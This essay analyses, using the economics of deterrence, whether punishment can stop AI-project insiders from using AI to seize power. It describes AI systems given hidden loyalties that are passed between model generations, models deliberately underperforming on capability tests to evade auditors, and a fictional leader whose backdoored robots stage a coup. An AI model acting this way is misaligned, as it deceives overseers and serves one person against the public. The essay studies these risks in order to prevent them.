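# Can the Threat of Punishment Restrain Insiders from Seizing Control of Powerful AI?

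## How deterrence is supposed to work, and why AI insiders may be an exception

Deterrence means discouraging an act through fear of its consequences. Criminal law, tax authorities, employers and armies all depend on it. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research for American policymakers, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its drawbacks, and the threat of punishment adds to the drawbacks.

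The theory may not apply to people who work inside advanced AI projects. Such a person might one day use AI to seize power that nobody could take back, and would then have little reason to fear a court.

### Insiders and seizures of control

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. For AI, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as a person with authorised access to an AI project's models, code, data or computing power. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the term to AI models, which can also act from within an organisation towards goals the organisation never set, but the argument about punishment concerns people.

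*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) singles out executives because they can overrule a project's controls. An engineer who wants unusual access has to ask for it, while a chief executive can often override the control, call the access a business need and influence whoever reviews it. Banerjee and Aarne think severe legal penalties deter insiders to some extent, but they worry that when a company makes a sudden leap in capability, its executives may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert the new system for their own ends. They also see a risk from junior staff, who work directly on training and whose actions attract less notice.

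A seizure of control is the use of AI to gain power over a project, a state or more, outside lawful limits and in a way others cannot reverse. That last condition separates it from most insider crime. Someone who copies a model and sells it may do enormous harm, but the police and the courts still function afterward.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a seizure might happen. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and it identifies three risk factors.

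**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced those people could obey a single person. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says US soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, so a president who wanted to overturn the constitution could expect little help from them. But he thinks it might be legal under current law to program robot soldiers to follow the president's instructions.

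A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The dangerous kind passes from one generation of AI systems to the next. For example, a chief executive whose researchers are AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually some of them would run military equipment. Forethought judged in April 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult at the time. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might soon acquire all three.

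**Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.** AI companies use their best models internally before anyone else gets them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts the gap at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic used internally from late February 2026 and announced in April. Insiders may also use versions without the public's safety filters. Many employees share this advantage now, but Forethought expects fewer to have it in future, because companies will restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff and AI will take over the work of the researchers who now need access. The chief executive may be the only person able to demand an exemption from these restrictions.

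These conditions reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce could plant secret loyalties in later systems, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could hide these loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. The secretly loyal systems could then underperform for everyone except that leader, including in capability tests. In the extreme case, no other person needs to know about the plan, so there is no accomplice who might refuse to help or report it.

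### Crime as a choice

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the economics of punishment to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. Economists then largely dropped the subject until 1968, when Gary Becker revived it with *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974).

Becker proposed treating crime like any other choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals want what other people want but face different incentives. The theory requires only that people respond to the odds and the stakes, and Becker denied that it requires perfect knowledge or rapid calculation.

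He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, psychological rewards included, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns income into utility. The gain Y appears in both halves of the formula. A convicted offender in Becker's model still has the proceeds and suffers the punishment on top of them.

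Now suppose the offender is risk-neutral, which means caring only about the average result. Utility can then be counted in money and the formula shrinks to Y − pf. Write G for the gain, S for the punishment, and count G as the improvement over staying honest. The person offends when

G > p × S

Polinsky and Shavell use the same condition for fines and prison terms. For an insider, G is how much better off they expect to be if the act succeeds, judged by their own values. S is the largest loss that any employer or court can impose, because assuming the worst available punishment gives deterrence its best chance. In ordinary crime, p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender.

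Becker expressed a prison term in money by adding the earnings the prisoner forgoes to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. By this measure, the same sentence is a greater punishment for someone who could earn more outside. A highly paid AI engineer therefore has more to lose from five years in prison than most thieves do.

### An engineer with a secret to sell

Suppose an engineer could sell one of the company's trade secrets for $2 million. Punishment would cost the engineer the equivalent of $5 million, counting the sentence, the ruined career and any money the court takes back. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million, which is more than the engineer would gain. If the chance is 0.3, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the theft pays. The break-even chance is the gain (G) divided by the cost of punishment (S),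 which here is 0.4.

The company and the state can therefore discourage the theft by improving detection until p passes 0.4 or, with p stuck at 0.3, by raising the penalty. At $7 million, the expected loss is $2.1 million and the engineer is better off honest. Deterrence theorists call the likelihood of punishment its certainty and the weight of punishment its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, traces the distinction back to Beccaria and refines it by separating being caught from what happens to the offender afterwards. The simple condition leaves out swiftness, which is how soon the punishment follows the act. A punishment ten years away presumably deters less than the same punishment next month, so delay works much like a cut in S.

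The engineer's decision also depends on their attitude to risk. At p = 0.3 the theft is worth $500,000 to the engineer on average, but a cautious engineer might well decline a 70 per cent chance of gaining $2 million because of the 30 per cent chance of losing $3 million. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to an increase in the severity of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its probability, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the increase in probability.

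One of Becker's remarks is important for AI. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, the state could cut the number of offences almost at will by raising the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain. The expense of police, courts and prisons prevents this. Becker takes for granted that a punishment larger than the gain exists and that the authorities will be there to impose it. Both assumptions are reasonable for trade secrets.

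### Punishment, denial and incapacitation

Raising p or S is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening a cost afterwards. Military strategists distinguish it from deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, describes punishment as inflicting pain that outweighs the benefits of an attack, and denial as making the target too difficult to take and hold. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares denial to securing a car. Thieves are more likely to try another one if they find cameras, an anti-theft device or nothing worth stealing on the seat.

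Denial would work on the engineer too. Suppose p is 0.3, so the theft pays. If the company then splits the secret between two systems, halving the chance of getting all of it out, the expected gain drops to $1 million. The penalty and the chance of suffering it have not changed, so the expected loss is still $1.5 million and the theft no longer pays.

Incapacitation removes a person's ability to offend, whatever that person wants. Prison both incapacitates and punishes, and the National Institute of Justice lists the two as separate purposes of a sentence. Becker observed that switching from fines to imprisonment would reduce offences for a time because prisoners cannot commit them. A company can incapacitate the engineer by cancelling their access. Without access, the engineer cannot take the secret, even if the offer rises to $50 million and regardless of whether they are frightened, reckless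 or bad at judging risks.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on punishment accepts Becker's account of choice and applies it to an insider who has a real prospect of seizing control:

1. Insiders weigh the expected gain from an act against the expected punishment.
2. Punishment has a ceiling.
3. The gain from seizing control far exceeds that ceiling.
4. Success removes whoever would punish.

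So no threat of punishment deters an insider from trying to seize control.

The conclusion applies only to deterrence by punishment and leaves open whether denial or incapacitation would work. It also does not apply to an engineer who sells a trade secret, because the gain is modest and judges will still be in office to punish the engineer after the sale.

Premise 1, that insiders weigh gain against punishment, requires their decision to depend on that weighing, though they need not calculate perfectly. The weighing can include conscience, because Becker counts psychological income along with money. Someone sickened by the thought of ruling others therefore has a small or negative G. The premise does not fit people who never think of seizing power or zealots who would go ahead whatever the punishment, because neither group is weighing anything. Forethought suggests that many of those who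 might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves with the chance, and the premise fits such people well.

Punishment has a ceiling only if there is a limit to the loss an employer or court can impose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth and a prison term cannot exceed life. The relevant ceiling is the one the insider perceives, because S, like G, depends on what a particular person stands to lose.

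The claim about gains in premise 3 is also about one person's values, so the harm a seizure would do to everyone else does not affect G. The insider must want what control would bring, whether that is rule for its own sake or the power to remake the world, much more than they dread the worst a court could do. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power and pursue their goals indefinitely, which would make the prize larger for anyone who cares about such things. Premise 3 needs the word "far" because a failed seizure brings the punishment without the prize, whereas Becker's thief keeps the proceeds even when convicted. The gain therefore has to be big enough to make up for the chance of failing.

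Premise 4 is partly true by definition. Seizing control means gaining power that others cannot reverse, so if a court could still jail the person responsible, no seizure has taken place. But the premise also depends on whether an insider could get that far. The state could still punish someone who took over a company, and other states, or perhaps a resentful successor, could punish someone who took over a state. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says resistance fades once people believe all the hard power backs a new regime, because opposing it then only gets them into trouble. The insider would also have to expect in advance to escape punishment, since a person who thinks it might still come after victory has something to fear, even if nobody would be left to impose it.

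## Gains larger than any punishment

Becker assumed that a state could always set the punishment above the gain. Later economists of crime dropped that assumption because there is a limit to what a state can take from an offender. Whether an insider's gain would exceed that limit, and by how much, depends heavily on what the insider wants power for.

### The most a court can take

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, and a prison term cannot exceed the offender's remaining life. More policing cannot raise the chance of punishment (p) above 1. The heaviest expected punishment a state can threaten is therefore the worst available punishment (S), imposed with certainty.

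Suppose S would leave a particular person 100 units worse off, on a scale of how good or bad outcomes are for them. If p is 0.6, the expected punishment is 60, and the threat deters that person from any crime that would gain them less than 60. Perfect policing would raise the expected punishment to 100. If a crime would gain them 600, they go ahead even when punishment is certain, because they come out 500 ahead.

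The last result holds only if the offender keeps the gain after conviction, as Becker's thief does. But an insider gets the 600 only by succeeding, so the incentive to try depends on both the size of the gain and the chance of success.

Adding years to a sentence also raises S less than one might expect. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, explains that the extra years come at the end, and a person who cares more about the present than the future gives them little weight. If each year matters 10 per cent less than the one before, a ten-year term is only 6.1 times as bad as a one-year term, a twenty-year term only 8.5 times as bad, and a sentence that never ended only ten times as bad. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, adds that much of the harm may come from the humiliation and stigma of having gone to prison at all,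 and that prisoners may get used to prison life. An executive with a public reputation would probably suffer much of the total loss on the day of conviction.

Discounting also reduces the value of the prize. Someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would value endless rule at only ten times a single year of it, so using AI to stay in power indefinitely would add little for them, though it would add a great deal for someone who is patient or cares what happens after their death.

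The ceiling on punishment has been higher in the past. Posner notes that some ancient societies made an offender's whole kinship group liable, which allowed fines larger than any one person could pay. He also suggests that medieval states reserved gruesome executions, such as drawing and quartering, for crimes like treason because ordinary hanging did not seem severe enough. A modern state could raise S the same way, but only by punishing innocent relatives or torturing people. Premise 2, that punishment has a ceiling, therefore depends partly on law and decency as well as on how long a person lives.

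The death penalty raises S, perhaps by a lot, but S stays finite. Posner argues that the average person would refuse any finite sum to die on the spot, because money is no use to the dead. That refusal doesn't show that the loss is infinite. The same person would accept quite modest sums to run a very small risk of death, and if death were infinitely bad, no payment could justify even that risk.

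### Offenders beyond the reach of any threat

Economists explain the existence of prisons partly by the ceiling on fines. Posner starts with the damages needed to deter a wrongdoer who often gets away with it:

D = L / p

Here L is the harm and p is the chance that the wrongdoer is caught and made to pay. If the harm is $10,000 and the chance of paying is one in ten, damages would have to be $100,000, which is more than many thieves own. Posner concludes that criminal law is designed mainly for people who could not pay, while lawsuits deter most affluent people.

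A wealthy AI executive does not fit this division. They could pay almost any ordinary damages, but even $10 billion is only a thousandth of $10 trillion. Shavell's explanation of when fines fail fits this case better, because he considers the size of the private benefit and the likelihood of escape as well as the offender's assets. If the benefit is large enough, fines cannot deter even a rich offender.

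Posner writes that when fines are not enough, a state can imprison or execute offenders, spend more on catching them, or prevent the crime. Prison and policing are both subject to the limits described above, but prevention does not require a punishment that outweighs the gain.

Like fines, prison fails to deter a crime when the benefit to the offender is large enough. Suppose the heaviest sanction would harm a person by 100, while the crime would benefit them by 200 and harm everyone else by 1,000. Shavell says that if deterrence is the only purpose of punishment and the authorities know these figures, the best sanction is none, because the person will offend anyway and punishing them adds the expense of prison to the harm already done.

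Real authorities do not know the figures. In another of Shavell's examples, the heaviest possible sanction is 50, some people would gain 40 from a harmful act, others would gain 70, and the state cannot tell them apart. A sanction of 40 deters the people with less to gain, while the others offend and are punished. The threat is worth making if it deters enough people to justify the cost of punishing the rest. Shavell adds that society should accept a higher cost when the harm is greater. A seizure of control would be so harmful that a law against it could be worthwhile even if it deterred only a minority of the insiders who might try. Convicting those who fail can also keep them from trying again, a benefit that this part of his analysis leaves out.

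### What an "unbounded" payoff means

Calling the payoff from seizing control "unbounded" could mean that the gain is infinite, that it is finite but larger than any punishment, or that nobody knows its upper limit.

Treating the gain from seizing power as infinite leads to implausible conclusions. A one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite gain is still worth an infinite amount, so an insider who valued power infinitely would try to seize it whatever the odds or the risk. Making success less likely would not discourage them either, so the argument would rule out deterrence by denial as well as by punishment. Such a person also could not rank a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success above one with a one-in-a-billion chance, since both would have the same infinite value.

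Not knowing the limit of an offender's gain is mainly a problem for whoever sets the penalty. Shavell observes that the authorities can predict whether a sanction will deter only if they know how much the offender stands to gain. A prosecutor can estimate what a stolen AI model would sell for, but nobody can look up how much a particular chief executive would value ruling a country. The gain could still be small or even negative, because the executive might hate ruling a country.

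The argument works even if the gain is finite, as long as it is larger than any punishment. If an insider would gain 600 from success and lose 100 from the worst punishment, the threat would not deter them when success is reasonably likely. Someone with limited desires could still gain that much, so refuting premise 3 would require showing that the limits are low, not just that they exist.

### Why a bigger prize may be worth little more

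There are good reasons to think human payoffs are bounded, and one of the oldest comes from the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, doubling with each further toss. The first possibility adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the average payout, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later one adds another dollar. The average payout is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

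Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution in 1738. He suggested that an extra dollar matters less the more a person already has, with utility rising as the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same utility, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The game is worth only $4 by this measure, if we ignore whatever else the player owns.

Logarithmic utility rises slowly but has no upper limit. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the paradox therefore returns if the prizes grow fast enough, because the expected utility becomes infinite again. Bounded utility avoids this problem because no prize can be worth more than some fixed amount. But if moral aims are valued this way, someone close to the bound would see almost no difference between saving one billion lives and saving two billion, and many people would reject that.

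Bounded utility weakens premise 3 when the insider already has a good life. Suppose the best possible outcome scores 100, the worst scores 0, and a rich, respected executive is at 90. Seizing control can add at most 10 points, while prison and disgrace could take away most of the 90. The executive would need to be very confident of success to find the attempt attractive.

### Ten trillion dollars against ten thousand

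The argument depends more on the shape of the utility curve than on almost anything else. Suppose an insider worth $10 million could control $10 trillion if they succeed, or lose all but $10,000 if they fail and a court punishes them. The table compares three ways they might value wealth. In the bounded case, utility is minus $10 million divided by wealth, so it starts at −1 and can never rise above zero.

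| How the insider values wealth | Gain from success | Loss from punishment | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: every dollar counts the same | About $10 trillion | $9.99 million | About 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic: every doubling counts the same | 13.8 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Bounded: −$10 million ÷ wealth | Just under 1 | 999 | About 0.001 |

On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold change in wealth counts for 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Going from $10 million to $10 trillion is six tenfold increases, a gain of 13.8, while falling to $10,000 is three tenfold decreases, a loss of 6.9. If the court left the insider with only $10, the fall would be six tenfold decreases and the loss would equal the gain.

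The same prize and the same punishment therefore produce ratios that differ by a factor of about a billion. Someone with logarithmic utility gains only twice what they could lose, even before counting prison, which hardly counts as "far" exceeding the punishment. If a life sentence were as bad for them as losing the money, the total loss would equal the gain. With the bounded curve, the punishment far outweighs the gain. Premise 3 looks secure only for people whose utility is close to linear.

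Beyond a certain point, more money adds little to almost anyone's personal comfort: $10 trillion buys little private luxury that $10 billion does not. But how much people value luxury may be a poor guide to how much they value power. Pikulina and Tergiman, two economists whose experiments are described below, open their paper with Bertrand Russell's remark that people who have a moderate degree of comfort "will pursue power rather than wealth".

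### Who might value power almost linearly

People who want to change the world are the clearest example of insiders who might gain more from seizing control than any punishment could take away. For someone who cares about patients, the thousandth hospital does about as much good as the first, provided enough people still need one. Similarly, for someone who wants to spread a religion or a political system, each further country matters roughly as much as the last. These returns eventually fall as the easy opportunities run out, but far more slowly than the returns on another house. Such people may also care about the distant future, so they would discount a lasting regime less heavily than a pleasure-seeker would. Prison would be as miserable for them as for anyone else, but they would weigh their own misery against all the hospitals they could build or converts they could win.

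Idealism can also make G, the gain from seizing power rather than staying honest, small or negative. An altruist who expects elected governments to use AI tolerably well sees less to gain from taking over. A careful altruist would also weigh the harm a seizure would do to others and the chance that their own plans are mistaken. Many moral and political beliefs forbid seizing power whatever the benefits. The dangerous idealist has large ambitions, trusts their own judgement far more than other people's, and thinks the ends justify the means.

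Fear of a rival can have a similar effect on someone with no great ambitions. On the same scale from 0 to 100, an executive might score their own rule at 100, ordinary government at 90, prison under ordinary government at 20 and a hated rival's rule at 0. If no rival threatened to take power, the executive would gain 10 points from a successful takeover and lose 70 if punished.

Now suppose they believe the rival has an even chance of seizing control unless they do so themselves. Staying honest is then worth 45, the average of 90 and 0, so they would gain 55 by succeeding. If they fail and go to prison, the rival may still take over, so that outcome is worth 10 on average, only 35 less than staying honest. The gain has risen from a seventh of the loss to more than one and a half times the loss, although utility is still bounded and the law has not changed.

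The executive in this example does not have to enjoy power, and might sincerely describe the seizure as self-defence. Two rival executives could each reason this way about the other. Heavier sentences would do little to calm them, but evidence that the other project could not be used for a takeover would make staying honest more valuable and so reduce G. Controls on one project can therefore help restrain the leaders of another.

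### Experiments on the value of control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people want control for its own sake. Participants chose whether to keep a decision or delegate it to a partner, and stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner in order to delegate. Keeping control and delegating each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. At the stated minimum, the participant treated the two gambles as equally good. Participants later valued the same gambles with no decision attached, and tended to value the one that had come with control less than the other. This implies that they had been giving up money for the right to decide.

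That could be because people like having power over others or merely because they dislike being subject to somebody else's choices. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate the two. Only the first motive would make ruling attractive in itself, since an insider who just wanted to be left alone could resign and live on their savings.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, devised a game to isolate power over others. In each pair of participants, player A made all the decisions. A could accept $12.30 for both players, or pay a price to set player B's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price varied by round, from minus 25 cents (A was paid to choose) to $2. Whenever the price was above zero, choosing for B left A with less money.

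A player might pay out of generosity, to give B the full $16.30, so the second half of the game tested for this. Players who had paid now saw the outcome they had chosen as a fixed offer, and could take it at the same cost to themselves or let both players have $12.30. Those who cared about B's earnings should pay again, while those who had enjoyed deciding should stop, because paying no longer gave them anything to decide.

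About 28 per cent of participants paid for power without caring about the outcome. They gave up more than 10 per cent of their potential earnings to choose B's pay, but paid nothing to bring about the same results when they no longer had that choice. Including people who also cared about B's earnings, about 36 per cent valued power. Another 47 per cent took the most money for themselves, as standard economic theory predicts.

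Among the participants who paid, nearly 94 per cent of those who cared about outcomes always gave B the maximum. Those who cared only about power chose amounts across almost the whole range. Pikulina and Tergiman infer that society is likely to be worse off when power-hungry people allocate its resources.

In one variation of the game, they lowered the maximum A could give from $16.30 to $12.30. About as many people still wanted power, but they would pay less for it. The group that paid purely for power almost disappeared when a charity took B's place, and also when paying meant that a computer would pick B's earnings at random. These people apparently wanted to determine another person's fate directly, and they valued this more when they had a wider choice.

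The experiments support one part of premise 3, that someone who enjoys power gains something from seizing control that a calculation in dollars misses. They also suggest that many people lack this motive, at least when a few dollars are at stake. Insiders may differ from the participants because, as Pikulina and Tergiman point out, people who value power are more likely to seek and reach positions of authority. The share of chief executives who value power could be well above 36 per cent.

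A preference for a $16.30 range over a $12.30 range cannot show whether the value of power keeps rising in proportion to its extent, for example whether ruling ten countries would be ten times as attractive as ruling one. That probably depends on why a person wants power. *Allure of Power* (2025), a later experiment that builds on the same game, separates the appeals of distribution, discretion and recognition. Running one famous company might satisfy a desire for recognition, but a person who wants to decide how resources are distributed has more to decide with every resource they add.

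### Whether AI would deliver the prize

So far the $10 trillion has been an assumption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt that AI could give anyone that much power quickly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Seizing control of a country is also an extremely open-ended task, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers.

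In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. Nobody took over a country just by owning the first power station. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, an insider with exclusive access to the best model would gain a commercial or military lead but would still need factories, soldiers and officials to turn it into control. Others would have time to catch up or intervene. The insider would therefore have less to gain, and a smaller chance of gaining it, than an enthusiast imagines.

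Some of these obstacles would matter less to a usurper than to a law-abiding company. Clinical trials are slow partly because regulators require them, and a dictator could abolish the requirement. But a dictator could not make patients' bodies respond faster, and might meet resistance that a lawful company would not. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the disagreement depends entirely on whether AI can do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, an insider might staff an organisation with AI and avoid much of the slow human change that Kapoor and colleagues describe. But theahura's argument is mainly about jobs, and an organisation run by AI would still have to overcome the people outside it.

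A better reply is that deterrence depends on what the insider believes. Kapoor and colleagues report that many AI company chief executives expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles and transform society. If those executives are wrong, an attempt to seize control would probably fail, but one of them could still try, expecting to succeed. The people with the best opportunity to seize control may therefore be among those most likely to overestimate what they would gain.

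Delay would also affect some insiders much more than others. Suppose the gain will be worth 600 when it arrives in twenty years. An insider who discounts at 10 per cent a year would value it at about 89 today, less than an immediate punishment of 100, while one who discounts at 1 per cent would value it at about 490. Slow progress would thus make impatient insiders easier to deter, but leave most of the temptation in place for an insider with a long-term plan for the world.

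## Punishment that success would cancel

A burglar who gets away with the jewels can still go to prison if the police solve the case a year later. But someone who tries to take over the police, the courts and the army faces the penalty for treason only if they fail, because if they succeed, nobody in the country can arrest them.

Economists have applied this reasoning to coups since the 1970s, when Gordon Tullock began writing about dictatorship. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte 2015) turns his ideas into a formula in which rebels are punished only if the government stays in office. Officials who rebel for power or rewards gain them only if the government falls, so unlike Becker's thief, they cannot both get what they wanted and be punished.

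### When an attempt pays

Let q be the chance of success as the insider sees it, and c the chance that punishment actually follows a failure. The attempt brings the gain G with probability q. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the insider then has a chance c of suffering the worst available punishment, S. The attempt pays when

qG > (1 − q)cS

Moving every term with q to the left gives q(G + cS) > cS, so the attempt begins to pay when the chance of success passes

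q = cS / (G + cS)

The table gives this threshold for four sizes of gain. For comparison, the first column of percentages shows what the threshold would be if punishment followed every attempt, successful or not.

| Gain compared with S | Everyone who tries suffers S | Everyone who fails suffers S | Half of those who fail suffer S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh | Never pays | 88% | 78% |
| Twice | 50% | 33% | 20% |
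| 100 times | 1% | 0.99% | 0.5% |
| A million times | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |

The top row describes the contented executive who would gain 10 points by ruling but lose 70 by going to prison. The second and fourth rows describe the insiders with logarithmic and linear utility who could win $10 trillion.

Premise 4, that success removes whoever would punish, matters most when the gain is modest. The contented executive would never try if punishment were certain even after success, but would try with a 90 per cent chance of success if winning put them beyond the law. Someone who would gain 100 times what a court could take away would try with a 1 per cent chance even if punishment were certain. Escaping punishment by winning would lower that threshold only to 0.99 per cent, because the prize already far outweighs the punishment.

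The threat of punishment deters insiders whose chance of success is below the threshold, so the argument's conclusion that no threat deters an insider from trying is too strong. For example, if failure is always punished, an insider who would gain twice S by succeeding and has a one-in-ten chance of success has an expected gain of 0.2 × S and an expected loss of 0.9 × S, so they stay honest.

When the gain is very large, G + cS is hardly bigger than G, so the threshold is close to cS/G. Doubling the punishment then roughly doubles the threshold, and halving c roughly halves it, but the threshold stays very small. If the gain is 100 times S, then even if a government could double the worst penalty, the threshold would rise only from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and an insider who put their chances of success at 5 per cent would still go ahead. Cutting those chances to half a per cent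 would stop them with the existing penalty. Restraint therefore depends mainly on keeping q very low through prevention. *Coups and Regimes*, a statistical study of coup attempts, starts from a similar hypothesis, that the expected outcome of a coup is critical to whether anyone attempts it.

Because q is the insider's own estimate, a control they do not know about or do not believe in may defeat an attempt without deterring it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders' legitimate access and detailed knowledge make their attacks more likely to succeed, so holding the job raises q.

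### Only failures come to court

If no court can try a successful usurper, the law of attempts is the only law that applies to seizures of control. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing attempts adds to deterrence, and that a court with full information can make the penalty for an attempt equal to the penalty for causing the harm. A court with less information should also find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. American criminal codes have traditionally punished attempts less severely than completed crimes, which for a seizure of control would reduce the only penalty available.

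If insiders are punished only when they fail, they also have a reason to wait. An insider with a 10 per cent chance of success today, who expects a 60 per cent chance in two years, has a strong reason to behave well until then. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same problem between states. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, accept any losses this caused, and wait until AI gave it overwhelming power. The paper adds that intentions may change as dominance comes within reach, so even sincere promises offer limited reassurance. This also applies to promises from a chief executive who has no wish to rule anyone today.

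### The case of Dr Reeves

Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional project leader, Dr Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government brings all its most advanced AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Reeves broad authority over it. He replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems. Fearing that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, he has these systems plant a secret loyalty to him that each generation of AI passes to the next. No outside organisation can detect this backdoor, and the military adopts drones, tanks and communication networks that contain it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

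Suppose control is worth 200 to Reeves and the worst punishment would be a loss of 100. When he first considers the backdoor, he might put his chance of success at 10 per cent. If failure always led to prison, he would expect to gain 20 and lose 90, and would leave the models alone. But he has no human accomplices, and a backdoor that failed to pass from one generation to the next might go unnoticed. If only one failure in ten leads to punishment, his expected loss drops to 9, which is less than his expected gain of 20, so the attempt is worthwhile for him.

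By the time his robots are in service, his chance of success might be 90 per cent. His expected gain is then 180, and his expected loss is only 10, even if every failure leads to prison. The threat of prison is strongest before he plants the backdoor, when he is most likely to fail and has least to lose by giving up. A law that punishes only the march on the White House applies far too late to deter him.

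His motives make him even harder to deter. Reeves wants to keep his technology away from the Pentagon and later acts to prevent a war, so his gain includes averting the disasters he believes would otherwise happen. But Forethought's scenario also favours him heavily, since he leads the only advanced project, his AI workforce obeys him perfectly, and the armed forces buy what it designs. A second project of similar ability, or a few human researchers left on the staff, could lower q and raise c enough to change his mind.

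### When others are still standing

When the story ends with Reeves's declaration, he controls a building and part of an army. Congress, the courts, state governors, allied governments and any military units with human crews may all still exist. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so he may not need to defeat all of these groups. But he does need them to stay out of it, and they could change their minds later.

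An insider who partly succeeds gains some of the prize, but others can still take it away. Suppose Reeves sees a 20 per cent chance of complete success, a 40 per cent chance of partial success, and a 40 per cent chance of failure followed by certain punishment. Partial success gives him power worth 60 to him before any punishment. If the surviving institutions then have a 50 per cent chance of punishing him, partial success is worth 60 − 50 = 10 and the whole attempt is worth 40 − 40 + 4 = 4, so he goes ahead. If they have a 90 per cent chance, partial success is worth −30 and the attempt −12, so he stays honest. In cases like this, premise 4 is false, and the threat of punishment can determine whether an insider makes the attempt.

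A usurper in this position would also have choices after taking power. *Electoral Reversals* models a coup plotter who decides first whether to seize power and then whether to hold elections. A usurper who could not keep power forever might prefer an orderly exit to waiting for arrest, especially if the survivors offered immunity in return.

The number of institutions that survive matters less than whether they can act independently. Dividing armed force among rival bodies is an old way to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how AI could undermine civilian control, concludes that the digital equivalent is useful only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery.

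For example, the police might arrest Reeves on a court's orders, loyal officers might retake the capital, or engineers might shut down the robots from a backup data centre. But if all three safeguards rely on the same communication network, he can disable them all by disabling the network. In Forethought's story, the military's communication networks are among the systems secretly loyal to him.

### Accomplices and rival companies

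A usurper may have most to fear from people on their own side. Apolte explains that Tullock thought dictators rarely fall to popular uprisings and must chiefly guard against the senior officials around them. "In a real sense a dictator lives in a state of nature," Tullock wrote. A usurper who succeeds gets rid of the courts, but the colleagues who helped are still there and now know how to seize power.

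*Rational Choice Round Robin and Rebellion* describes how the leader of a failed rebellion bears most of the punishment while followers largely escape it. Everyone who wants a rebellion would therefore rather follow than lead, so it may never start. An insider with an obedient AI workforce still has to accept the leader's risk but doesn't have to recruit followers.

If a plot does need human support, the threat of punishment can collapse suddenly. In Apolte's model, each person who changes sides makes the government less likely to survive, and so less likely to punish anyone. Suppose an officer would gain twice as much from a successful coup as he would lose from a failed one, and the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if none of his colleagues joins. Joining becomes worthwhile once he expects about 26 per cent of them to join. His decision encourages others, who encourage more.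 The government could try to stop this with harsher penalties, but Apolte observes that expectations may shift so fast that no feasible increase in penalties would be enough.

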